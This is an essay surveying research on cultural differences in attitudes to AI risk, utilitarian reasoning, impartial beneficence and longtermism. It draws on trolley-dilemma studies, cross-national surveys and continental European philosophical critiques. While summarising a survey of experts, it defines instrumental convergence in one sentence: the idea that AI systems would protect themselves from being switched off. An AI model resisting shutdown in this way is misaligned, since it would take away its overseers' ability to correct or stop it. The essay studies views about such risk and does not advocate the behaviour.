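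The interviews provide better evidence of a divide between companies and universities than between countries. Researchers at the leading AI companies said that their employers encouraged them to discuss the automation of AI research. Academics were more doubtful, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The national comparison is hard to interpret because all five companies that Field and colleagues count as leading are American-owned. A researcher in Germany or China is therefore more likely to work elsewhere, and an attitude that seems German may just be common among academics. Participants also placed Britain among the sceptical countries, although effective altruism began there, so living near the movement doesn't seem to be enough to make researchers believe in an intelligence explosion.

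Researchers who doubt an intelligence explosion can still expect human-level AI soon, as Asian graduates in the AI Impacts survey did. They can also fear a catastrophe, since a terrorist could cause one with a capable AI system that doesn't improve itself.

### Unfamiliar ideas and the missing question

Regional differences may also arise because some researchers have never come across the main arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Around 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves from being switched off. Respondents who knew the concept better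 were less likely to think the risks are overstated.

That correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation), and it doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, because worried people may be the ones who look them up. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge, and they were unusually concerned and unusually well read on the subject. Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, which were three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article. None clearly changed their opinions. Field did not compare regions, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the argument to researchers abroad would persuade them to agree with effective altruists.

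There is no good evidence that researchers educated in Europe or Asia rate the danger lower than those educated in North America. They also don't seem to need effective altruism to take it seriously, since the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5% even among people who had hardly thought about the subject.

None of these studies measures attitudes to longtermism. Nobody asked the participants whether future people matter as much as people alive today, or whether it is a loss if happy people are never born. A professor in Paris who puts the risk at 1% may still be a longtermist and find that risk alarming.

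## Does the appeal of utilitarian reasoning differ between cultures?

Someone can agree that AI is dangerous and still dislike how effective altruists reason about it, which is to add up lives and choose the larger total. The effective-altruist case might spread more easily in countries where people find this reasoning more natural. Psychologists have tested moral reasoning in dozens of countries, mostly by asking people whether they would kill one person to save five. People in China and Japan say yes less often than Americans do, but it isn't clear why. The results also may not carry over to effective-altruist arguments, which rarely ask anyone to accept a killing.

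### Switch, loop and footbridge

The three standard dilemmas involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody intervenes. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the loop dilemma, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley will reach them unless the one person's body stops it. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path.

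Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would answer the switch, loop and footbridge dilemmas the same way, so any difference between the answers must come from something else. In the switch dilemma, the death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In the loop dilemma, the five are saved only if someone is on the side track, so the death looks more like a means of saving them. The footbridge dilemma adds physical force against the victim. Comparing answers to loop and switch therefore roughly measures how much people object to using someone as a means, and comparing footbridge and loop does the same for force.

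Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put all three dilemmas to 70,000 people through the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch dilemma and least often in the footbridge dilemma. The national averages were 81% for switch, 72% for loop and 51% for footbridge.

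The level of acceptance varied much more than the order. The table's country figures for the Moral Machine study come from the Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020). Its results from a 2012 paper by Ahlenius and Tännsjö come from Jiang and Harvey's *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025).

| Sample | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
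| Moral Machine, average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% |
| Moral Machine, Germany | 82% | 49% |
| Moral Machine, China | 58% | 32% |
| 2012 paper, United States | 81% | 39% |
| 2012 paper, China | 52% | 22% |

Most Western countries had switch figures close to Germany's, so these results don't suggest that people in mainland Europe are especially hostile to utilitarian answers. Responses vary much more within Asia. In Vietnam 66% would push the man off the bridge, twice the Chinese figure and well above the German one. Awad and colleagues point out that the United States is among the Western countries most accepting of utilitarian answers, while China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones. Earlier studies often compared just these countries, so they probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

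The Moral Machine's visitors were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. The results are therefore a poor guide to national opinion, though young, educated men probably resemble AI researchers more than the general public does. Self-selection doesn't seem to fully explain the lower Chinese figure, because the 2012 paper found a similar gap in large random samples. No African country had enough visitors to be included, and the only Latin American countries included were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico.

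### Friends who are hard to replace

Awad and colleagues think that part of the variation comes from relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where relational mobility is low, people have few chances to replace their friends and colleagues, so they risk more by expressing an opinion that offends them, such as a willingness to sacrifice someone. In four experiments with 2,086 people, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, found that people consistently preferred partners who refused to harm one person to save many.

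Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with acceptance of the sacrifice at 0.67 for switch, 0.56 for loop and 0.64 for footbridge. It accounts for 31% to 45% of the variation between countries, and the association held when Awad and colleagues controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. Most of the association came from Asia, where the correlations reached 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93, but the published significance levels imply that these figures rest on only six countries. The other countries cluster at high mobility and high acceptance, so relational mobility does little to explain why a Brazilian and a German might disagree.

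A second large study casts doubt on a broader version of this explanation. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, collected ratings from 27,502 people in 45 countries. They found no evidence for their prediction that people in collectivist countries, where group ties matter more, would accept fewer sacrifices. People in Western, Eastern and Southern countries all objected more when the sacrifice required physical force, which supports Awad and colleagues on another point.

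The main analysis by Bago and colleagues excluded 80.6% of participants, many because they already knew the trolley problem. The objection to force also appeared when the team included everyone. Relational mobility and collectivism are different, so both studies' findings can be correct, but "individualist West, collectivist East" seems too simple a description of who accepts these sacrifices.

### Would you do it, and would others approve?

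A person who refuses to pull the lever in a trolley dilemma may think pulling it is wrong, or may think it is right but fear what others will say. Jiang and Harvey tried to separate these two reasons. For each dilemma, 94 English and 94 Chinese participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, then how likely they would be to make it themselves.

Both groups gave similar answers to the first question. On the second, the English participants were 0.28 standard deviations more willing to act. The Chinese participants seemed to expect about as much approval as the English participants did, but seemed less willing to act when many people would disapprove. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants gave more weight to those people's opinions, but say this is speculative. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant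 (p = 0.075), and the Chinese participants were on average 13 years younger and more often women.

A Japanese experiment also found that people didn't want to be responsible for a death. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 119 female students five seconds to answer the switch dilemma, and 52.9% said they should pull the lever. The share fell to 43.7% when they answered again without a time limit, and to 37.0% after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

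An influential theory in moral psychology predicts the opposite, that our gut reaction forbids the harm and slower reasoning leads us to accept it for the sake of the greater number. Utilitarians have often made a similar claim, that people who reflect carefully will come to share their view, but these students moved away from it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also asked the students about their reasons. Students who didn't want to be responsible for harming the one person were less likely to pull the lever, whereas belief in that person's dignity and rights had no consistent effect. The students filled in this questionnaire between their first and second answers, and being asked whether they would regret the death may have made them more reluctant to cause it. The experiment also had no comparison group in another country, so it can't show that Japanese students differ from anyone else.

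### One answer, three possible reasons

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, argue that these studies are generally hard to interpret because the utilitarian choice in the usual dilemmas is to act and the alternative is to do nothing. They suggest changing the footbridge dilemma so that the man is already falling and the bystander can save him by grabbing his arm, but the trolley will then kill the five. Some people would neither push nor grab him because they avoid action, so it would be a mistake to describe them as following a rule against killing.

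Gawronski and Ng use a model with three numbers, each between 0 and 1. *C* is the probability that the consequences settle a person's answer. If they don't, *N* is the probability that a moral norm settles it. If neither does, *I* is the probability that the person does nothing. In a dilemma like the switch case, where acting breaks a norm but saves more people, the probability of acting is

*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

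In an invented example, *C* is 0.5 and *N* is 0.2 in both Germany and China, so people in the two countries care equally about consequences and equally about norms. If *I*, the reluctance to intervene, is 0.2 in Germany and 0.8 in China, 82% of Germans and 58% of Chinese people will pull the lever. These percentages match the actual Moral Machine figures, so reluctance to intervene could in principle explain the whole difference.

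To estimate the three numbers, researchers need four versions of each dilemma, including some where acting does more harm than good and some where a norm requires action. They have done this in countries including China, Germany, Iran and Japan. The Moral Machine data can't provide these estimates because all three of its dilemmas are of the same type.

### Nicaragua and Papua

Results from small rural communities cast further doubt on national or regional generalisations. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) reports responses from a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua who live mainly by farming. In the switch dilemma, 93.5% of respondents said they would divert the trolley, and in the footbridge dilemma, 78.1% said they would push the man off the bridge. Because trolleys are unfamiliar there, the researchers also asked about a cattle stampede.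 About 94% said they would close a gate to send the cattle towards one man instead of five, and 62.1% said they would push a man into their path. Of the comparable figures in the Moral Machine study, only Vietnam's footbridge figure was higher than any of these.

In a second round, 120 villagers rated what the man in each story had done, and many explained their ratings without being asked. Nearly three quarters of the comments gave a utilitarian reason, though some of these reasons were unusually practical. One person said that burying five people was a lot of work, and another worried about the children the five would leave behind. A third said the Mayangna were too few to lose five people. This last reason depends on the number of lives lost, but it is about the survival of one community and has little to do with treating all strangers equally.

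The villagers' answers were not very stable. Among the 47 in both rounds of the first study, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. Even so, neither education nor wealth obviously explains such high acceptance, since Winking and Koster had noted earlier research linking less schooling and lower economic status to the opposite answer.

The Yali, who farm in the highlands of Papua in Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five. Some told researchers that they feared revenge from the dead man's relatives. In PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person*, Michał Białek, one of the researchers, says that the relatives might attack the person responsible, that person's family or even the whole village. The Yali who refused may therefore have been weighing the consequences. If sacrificing the man could start a feud that killed ten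 people, a utilitarian should refuse too, and a survey would wrongly count that answer as a rejection of utilitarianism.

### The two halves of utilitarianism

In March 2017, disability activists prevented Peter Singer from speaking by video link to an effective altruism club at a Canadian university. Singer's arguments for giving to charity had inspired the club, but the activists were protesting against his view that it can be right to kill a severely disabled baby. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, use the incident to show that utilitarianism has two parts that ordinary people find attractive or repellent for different reasons. One is impartial beneficence, the demand that we help strangers as much as those close to us. The other is instrumental harm, the permission to harm some people to save more.

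Trolley dilemmas measure only attitudes to instrumental harm. To measure attitudes to impartial beneficence as well, Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about impartial beneficence, including the statement that we must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save another person's life. The other four are about instrumental harm. One of these, as reprinted in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, permits torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Each set has its own average score.

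Among ordinary people, scores for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent, so whether someone would push the man off the bridge is almost no guide to whether they would help strangers abroad. People with more empathy and more concern for future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm, and more religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence. The two scores rose and fell together only among moral philosophers. The gap between China and Germany on trolley dilemmas is therefore not evidence that people in China care less about strangers.

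Effective altruists depend mainly on impartial beneficence, but they also accept instrumental harm more than other people do. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 demographically similar adults. The effective altruists scored highest on both impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm. They may have accepted instrumental harm before they joined, or come to accept it through the philosophy they read afterwards, as the pattern among moral philosophers might suggest. The organ donors show that accepting instrumental harm isn't necessary for extreme generosity to strangers.

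The effective altruists also put less weight than the other adults on family loyalty, deference to authority and returning favours. Law and colleagues compared altruists with other adults, not people from different cultures, so we can't infer from their results whether the movement is less attractive where family duties are strong. People who valued family loyalty more were less inclined to help distant strangers effectively, while those who valued loyalty to their group more were more inclined to do so.

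### Is impartiality popular abroad?

The best cross-national evidence on impartial beneficence comes from the pandemic. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries, including Brazil, Chile, China, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The samples broadly matched each country's population in age and gender. Participants read about leaders who took positions on dilemmas that governments then faced. Two of the five dilemmas concerned impartial beneficence, and in these the leader wanted either to send scarce medicine or protective equipment wherever people needed it most or to keep it for the country's own citizens. The other three concerned instrumental harm, for example whether to give ventilators to younger patients first.

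People put more trust in leaders who supported impartial beneficence and less in leaders who supported instrumental harm. Participants showed the same pattern when they voted on who should control a group donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. This is a stronger test than asking people whom they trust, because a bad choice could cost the charity money.

These results suggest that admiration for impartiality isn't limited to Americans and the British. However, admiring a leader who shares medicine with foreigners demands much less than giving away a tenth of one's own income. Participants may also have thought the impartial leader was kind without believing that everyone should be impartial. The main result combines all 22 countries, so it doesn't show where impartiality is most popular.

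Researchers could in principle use the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to compare cultures, since it has been translated into several languages. A French validation, *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (2023), reports averages of 4.10 for impartial beneficence and 3.19 for instrumental harm, where 4 is the midpoint. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) also validates a translation, and *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) uses a Chinese version in which answers to both sets of statements were fairly consistent. These studies don't support a ranking of countries, because the Chinese version has six points instead of seven and the samples were not designed to match each other. The statements may also be more demanding in some places than in others. For example, a person who doesn't trust the local hospital has an extra reason to disagree that we should feel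 obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it.

Researchers do not seem to have surveyed people in many countries on whether they would choose a charity because it does more good, even if it helps strangers abroad. The closest study is *Demographic variation in charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* (2025), which covers 202,898 people but measures whether they give and help, not how they choose whom to help. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) examines that choice but doesn't compare countries. Its participants divided money between a charity for children in their own country and one for children around the world, and gave about 38% to the second.

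### From national averages to AI researchers

Even if a better survey found that people in one country were less impartial than people in another, it would be risky to infer much about the movement's prospects there. Kahane and colleagues report that the median Briton gives £168 a year to charity, while someone on the median salary who gave the 10% that many effective altruists pledge would give about £2,700. None of the four most popular causes in Britain focuses on the developing world. Most Britons do not behave like effective altruists, but the movement grew up in Britain because it needed only a small, unusual minority to get started.

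AI researchers are also a small and unusual group. They have spent years in technical education, often in another country, and are used to comparing options numerically. No trolley study has compared AI researchers from different countries. The closest available substitutes are the young, educated men who used the Moral Machine, and even in China most of its users would divert the trolley.

Researchers can also accept the case for working on AI risk without accepting instrumental harm. Greaves and MacAskill's argument excludes actions that break a serious moral constraint, and researchers can study how AI systems fail without sacrificing anyone. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument doesn't require impartial beneficence either, since it leaves out foreigners. Support for instrumental harm could still damage the movement's reputation. If researchers associate effective altruism with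 the views that the protesters in Canada opposed, they may distrust its members on other subjects, including AI.

A small difference in averages could matter more if the movement attracts only people with extreme views. Suppose that only the most utilitarian 1% of English people would ever join, and that Chinese people are on average less utilitarian by 0.28 standard deviations, the gap Jiang and Harvey found in willingness to act. If opinions in both countries follow bell curves of the same width, about 0.46% of Chinese people would be utilitarian enough to join, less than half the English rate. But China has about 25 times as many people as England, so it would still have over ten times as many potential members. A difference in moral outlook of this size therefore can't explain why the 2024 EA Survey had about four times as many respondents in the UK as in Brazil, China, India and the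 Philippines combined.

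## Does concern for distant generations differ between rich and poor countries?

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures what people would do for strangers alive today, but longtermists also ask us to care about strangers who may live thousands of years from now. When researchers ask people directly, those in poorer countries tend to express at least as much concern for future generations as those in richer ones. The longtermist case for working on AI would be harder to make in poorer countries if people there cared less about distant generations, perhaps because they have more urgent problems.

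### Measuring longtermist beliefs

In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire to measure how far ordinary people agree with longtermism. They divided the view into three beliefs: that we should keep future people in mind, that we have a responsibility to protect them, and that our actions now can make a difference to them. They wrote 20 statements based on two longtermist books, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*, dropped three, added 11 with help from ChatGPT, and kept seven of the resulting 28. One of the seven is practically a definition of longtermism: "Positively influencing the long term future is a key moral priority of our time."

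In a later version, people rate each statement from 0 to 100 four times, thinking of humanity 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Someone whose ratings stay high all four times counts as impartial between generations.

Syropoulos and colleagues expected people's longtermism scores to rise with impartial beneficence but not with instrumental harm. If they are right, the way people in a country answer trolley dilemmas is a poor guide to their attitude to longtermism.

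The scale doesn't measure strong longtermism, because a person could agree with all three beliefs and still prioritize people alive today, or refuse to spend money on a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction.

### Twelve principles in seven countries

The widest direct comparison, *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), uses a different questionnaire. It surveyed 3,619 people online in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa between November 2024 and January 2025. Participants rated twelve principles about what we owe future generations on a scale from 0 (highly inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate), where 4 means "somewhat appropriate" and 5 means "appropriate".

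The utilitarian principle is that we should maximise the total well-being of present and future people. Another principle, close to a concern about existential risk, is that we should make sure our actions don't end humanity and civilisation. The last column of the table shows each country's score for the utilitarian principle minus its average for all twelve principles.

| Country | Utilitarian principle | Survival of humanity | Average of all twelve | Utilitarian minus average |
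|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.65 | 4.91 | 4.77 | −0.12 |
| France | 4.66 | 5.01 | 4.79 | −0.13 |
| Japan | 4.19 | 4.60 | 4.35 | −0.16 |
| China | 4.86 | 5.21 | 4.99 | −0.13 |
| India | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.19 | −0.02 |
| UAE | 5.17 | 5.25 | 5.28 | −0.11 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 5.27 | 5.24 | −0.17 |

Participants in India and the UAE gave the utilitarian principle the highest scores, and those in Japan gave it the lowest. Chinese participants scored it higher than Americans did, although people in China are less willing than Americans to sacrifice one person in trolley dilemmas.

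But in every country the utilitarian principle scored slightly below the average for all twelve principles, and by a similar amount. People in India, the UAE and South Africa rated almost every principle higher, and people in Japan rated almost every one lower, so the differences between countries have little to do with utilitarianism. Hiromitsu and colleagues note that a general tendency to call most of the principles good dominated the answers. Indians may care more about future generations than Japanese people do, or they may be more willing to give high ratings.

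Hiromitsu and colleagues divide the principles into two groups. "Survival Justice" covers avoiding irreversible harm and keeping nature and society going, and includes the principle about the survival of humanity. "Distributive Justice" covers how to share benefits and burdens between generations and the institutions that make such sharing legitimate, and includes the utilitarian principle.

After adjustment for age, education, urban residence and several other characteristics, Japanese participants scored 0.23 points below Americans on Survival Justice and 0.49 points below on Distributive Justice. Participants in India, the UAE and South Africa scored 0.36 to 0.49 points above Americans on both. Chinese participants did not differ significantly from Americans on either.

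They suggest that people in growing economies care about both survival and distribution, while people in ageing, shrinking societies such as Japan concentrate on avoiding collapse. Seven countries are too few to test this explanation, and they don't fit it very well. Survival Justice outscored Distributive Justice by more in South Africa, where half the population is under 28, than in the much older United States. The two groups are also somewhat uncertain, because a statistical search for clusters in the combined answers found no stable pattern. The grouping therefore relies mainly on differences between the seven countries' average scores.

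The survey doesn't allow a clean comparison of rich and poor countries either. The UAE had the highest average, and Hiromitsu and colleagues call it an emerging economy, but the World Bank classes it as high-income. The participants from poorer countries were also not typical of their populations. In India, 83% of participants had a degree and 83% lived in cities, compared with 33% and 36% in the United States. Adjusting for education and residence helps, but it can't show what Indian farmers think if hardly any took part.

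### Reasons for banning a technology

Hiromitsu and colleagues also asked participants to imagine an advanced technology, "e.g., artificial intelligence or nuclear technology", that would benefit people today but harm people in the future. In this scenario, the government proposes to ban the technology's development and appeals to each of the twelve principles in turn. Participants selected every principle they found persuasive.

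Avoiding harm to future people was the most popular reason, chosen by 36%, followed by the survival of humanity with 33%. Only 24% chose maximising total well-being. The argument from harm beat the utilitarian argument in all seven countries, but by very different margins:

| Country | Avoiding harm | Survival of humanity | Maximising total well-being | No principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | 26% | 20% | 17% |
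| France | 31% | 32% | 17% | 16% |
| Japan | 36% | 32% | 12% | 16% |
| China | 37% | 37% | 27% | 7% |
| India | 40% | 36% | 33% | 5% |
| UAE | 39% | 33% | 26% | 6% |
| South Africa | 39% | 34% | 28% | 11% |

Japanese participants were three times as likely to choose preventing harm as they were to choose total well-being. Arguments about preventing harm would probably do more to persuade the Japanese or French public to restrict AI than calculations of how many future lives are at stake.

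The survey had no question about a ban, so these figures don't show how many people would support one. Participants also had to assume that the technology would harm future people, which many people doubt in the case of AI.

Most respondents who found no principle persuasive had still rated the principles favourably. Hiromitsu and colleagues conclude that these people object to the policy more than to the ethics. The evidence for this is reasonable in a parallel question about climate change, where 18% of such respondents mentioned tax when explaining their answer, but weak for technology, where only 17 of 405 mentioned a ban.

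### Poor countries are not the same as poor people

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about poorer countries in *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*. They compared poverty and income inequality in 144 countries with two national indices. Long Term Orientation scores cultures on whether their values and education prepare them for the future. The Intergenerational Solidarity Index combines nine environmental, economic and social indicators of how well countries protect future generations.

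Poorer and more unequal countries scored lower on both indices, even after Law and colleagues adjusted for democracy, national income and population. Poverty alone accounted for 10% of the variation in Long Term Orientation and 35% in the Intergenerational Solidarity Index. Law and colleagues acknowledge that the result for inequality is partly circular, because income inequality is one of the nine indicators in the solidarity index.

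National averages can't show that poor people care less about the future than rich people do. Suppose that 80% of people in one country are poor, and that on some measure of concern the poor score 3 and the rich score 2. The national average is 2.8. In a second country only 20% are poor, the poor score 5 and the rich score 4, so the average is 4.2. The richer country has the higher average, yet in both countries poor people care more than rich people. Drawing conclusions about individuals from national averages is called the ecological fallacy. A country may also score low on the solidarity index simply because its government has little money to spend on future generations.

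Law and colleagues warn against this fallacy, so they also looked at individuals. They used four rounds of the Eurobarometer, a regular European opinion survey, covering 123,502 people in 34 countries and regions between 2009 and 2011. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social status and rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that "we need to reform to benefit future generations" even if it meant some sacrifices now.

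People who placed themselves higher on the ladder agreed slightly more. Each step up corresponded to an increase of 0.047 points, so someone on the top step would score about 0.4 points higher than someone on the bottom. The association was stronger in more equal countries. Only 7% of the variation in answers was between countries, so nationality is a poor predictor of how obliged a European feels to future generations.

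The wording of the question makes the result harder to interpret. Many European governments were cutting spending in the years after the financial crisis, so participants could easily have taken "reform" and "sacrifices" to mean those cuts. A pensioner on a low step who cared a great deal about future generations might still have disagreed because she expected to bear the cost. The statement also doesn't specify how distant those generations are, so some participants may have been thinking of their grandchildren.

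In a third study, 1,264 Americans received $5, $10 or $20 in a game and decided how much to give to charities that protect future generations. Ten of them, chosen at random, had their decisions carried out with real money. The amount people received didn't affect the share they gave, but that share was about two percentage points higher for each step up the status ladder. The status difference may only mean that $10 matters more to someone short of money. Agreement with longtermist statements predicted the share about twice as strongly as status did.

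None of this evidence about individuals comes from a poor country, so it can't show whether a low-paid worker in Lagos feels less obliged to future generations than a banker there. African researchers' own accounts of present and future needs are better evidence of their views.

### Why people and policies can point in different directions

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hiromitsu and colleagues recorded what people say, and people can agree with a principle without giving anything up. The solidarity index mostly describes conditions and policies. A South African can sincerely rate the survival of humanity 6 out of 6 while living under a government that can't afford to do much about it.

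Long Term Orientation is also based on people's answers, so cost doesn't explain the low scores on it. But that index measures how a society prepares for its own future. A family can save for years to educate its children without having any opinion about people born in the year 5000, and someone who cares about those people may not be able to save.

The choice of participants probably affects the results too. If higher-status people in India feel more obliged to future generations, as higher-status people in Europe do, a survey of urban Indian graduates will overstate concern in India as a whole.

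In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom to divide 100 points of "moral concern" between family and friends, strangers, nature and future generations, so that no one could rate every group highly. Among those who had not read any argument about the future, people outside the rich Western countries gave more to future generations and less to family and friends. This supports the idea that the high ratings in poorer countries reflect more than a habit of agreeing.

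This evidence isn't conclusive, however. The Australian and British participants came from one recruitment website, and everyone else came from another. The survey was only in English, and participants in Argentina, the Philippines and South Africa had to pass an English test, so they were probably better educated than most people in their countries. The same participants also completed the later version of the longtermism scale. Argentinians and Filipinos scored higher than Australians and Britons, but statistical checks gave only partial evidence that people in different countries understood the statements the same way.

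### Can an argument change people's minds?

Law and colleagues collected these answers as part of three experiments with 8,775 participants, which tested whether longtermist arguments increase concern for future people. They used a thought experiment from *What We Owe the Future*, in which a hiker drops a glass bottle, which shatters on the path, and then hears a child coming. Most people would pick up the pieces, and MacAskill asks whether it matters if the child will cut herself in a week, a decade or a century. Participants then read that future lives are as valuable as ours and wrote briefly about what they could do to help, while a control group read nothing.

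In the first experiment, the exercise raised the moral standing Americans gave to future generations by 0.25 standard deviations. Participants could raise it without lowering anyone else's. In the second, Americans had to divide 100 points. The control group gave 66 points to family, friends and acquaintances, while those who had done the exercise gave them 63 and gave some of the difference to future generations.

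The third experiment had about 5,600 participants across the five countries. The exercise raised their average score on the longtermism scale from about 70 to 76 out of 100. The effect was similar in every country, though it narrowly missed statistical significance in the small Argentine sample. The exercise had much less effect on how participants divided the points. Future generations received about 11 points instead of 10, and the increase was significant in only three countries.

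These results give no sign that the argument works only on Americans or Britons. But Law and colleagues told participants the right answer ("Harm is harm, whenever it occurs") shortly before asking for their views, so some may have repeated what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers also measured the effect immediately, so they don't know whether it lasts. A change of one point in 100 is unlikely to make anyone choose a different career.

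The example of the child on the path also makes the argument easy to accept, because she will exist whatever we do and picking up some glass is certain to help her. Accepting the longtermist argument about extinction means regretting that some children will never be born, and giving up something now for a small chance of preventing that. None of the three experiments tested whether people in these countries find this harder part of the argument convincing.

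### Seven generations

Concern for distant descendants is much older than longtermism. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of six Indigenous nations in North America, hold that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation after them. A written version of their Great Law tells leaders to "have always in view not only the present but also the coming generations". One of the seven statements in the Longtermism Beliefs Scale repeats this almost word for word, so agreeing with it is weak evidence that someone has accepted longtermist ideas from Oxford.

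In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked 3,876 Americans how far ahead concern for future generations should reach, counting 25 years as a generation. About a fifth were impartial between generations on the longtermism scale. On average, this group thought that people should consider 19 generations when making collective decisions, and that governments should consider 14. The other participants gave averages of about nine and eight. The answers varied enormously, so a few very large ones probably raised all these averages.

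In another of the studies, participants rated the moral standing of each of the next 50 generations from 0 to 3. Among those who were not impartial, the average rating stayed at or above 1 for the first seven generations and fell to 0.92 for the eighth. Law and colleagues find the match with the Haudenosaunee seven-generation principle striking. The match depends on using 1 as the cutoff, though, because concern declined gradually and 0.92 is hardly different from 1. The broken-glass exercise extended people's concern from about 250 years ahead to about 1,000.

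All the participants were American, so the study can't show whether people elsewhere look equally far ahead, or how Haudenosaunee people would answer. It does show that ordinary concern for the future can cover much less of it than longtermism does. Seven generations is 175 years. At ten billion lives per century, about 17.5 billion people would be born in that time, less than 0.02% of the 10¹⁴ future people in the more cautious version of Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. Someone who cares only about those seven generations would disregard nearly everyone in that calculation, but would still have a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next few decades.

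## What do philosophers in continental Europe object to?

Critics in continental Europe have attacked the longtermist argument for its use of probabilities, its adding up of lives, its politics and the idea of superintelligence. Most of these objections concern the longtermist justification for working on AI risk and don't dispute the danger itself. Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Hans Jonas, two philosophers who wrote a great deal about catastrophe, offer reasons for preventing human extinction that don't depend on longtermism.

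We can't infer from these writers' work how many AI researchers in Paris or Munich agree with them. Some were writing about climate change, nuclear weapons or utilitarianism in general, so applying their arguments to AI takes an extra step.

### Catastrophes without probabilities

Dupuy, a French philosopher who has taught at the École polytechnique and Stanford, believes that technology could destroy humanity and that nobody can calculate the odds. *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, which he first presented in 2005, starts from a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each drew in 1921. A risk has a probability that we can estimate from how often similar things have happened, as insurers do with house fires. Without such a record, we face uncertainty. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage set the distinction aside by treating probabilities as a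 description of how a consistent person chooses. Ord's 10% for an AI catastrophe, which comes from two personal judgments, is this kind of probability.

Dupuy objects that Savage's method treats things we can never find out as if we merely hadn't found them out yet. An ecosystem can absorb damage for a long time and then collapse at a threshold, with no alarm until it is too late. In a technical system, a small accident early on can grow until it determines everything that follows. Nobody can predict events that depend on future discoveries either, because predicting a discovery would mean already having made it. His case against expected value runs roughly as follows:

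1. An expected-value calculation needs a meaningful probability for each outcome.
2. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no frequency, and more research can't supply the missing number.
3. So expected value can't tell us how much to spend on preventing it.

Dupuy also thinks that probabilities leave out part of how we judge decisions. If an urn holds two black balls for every white one, betting on black is right even if the ball turns out to be white. But if a man drives home drunk and brakes too late at a crossing, we judge him much more harshly if he kills a child there than if the crossing is empty, although he took the same gamble. Dupuy thinks humanity's gamble on its own technologies is more like the driver's than the bet on the urn.

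Roland Wenzlhuemer, a historian in Munich, raises a similar objection against longtermists. *Dreaming in millennia* (2026) compares their calculations to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets. Most of these factors are guesses, because we know of only one inhabited planet, so the answer is less precise than it looks. Wenzlhuemer thinks longtermists are also guessing at the risk of extinction, the number of future people and our power to affect them.

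Longtermists can reply that everyone who sets a budget acts on some view of the odds. A government that spends nothing on AI safety acts as if the danger, or its own ability to reduce it, were close to zero. Wenzlhuemer anticipates this reply and answers that no amount of research will help, because information becomes scarcer in principle the further ahead we look. That is true of most events, but not of extinction. If everyone dies in 2040, nobody will be alive in 3040, and we can recognize that loss without tracing a thousand years of causes.

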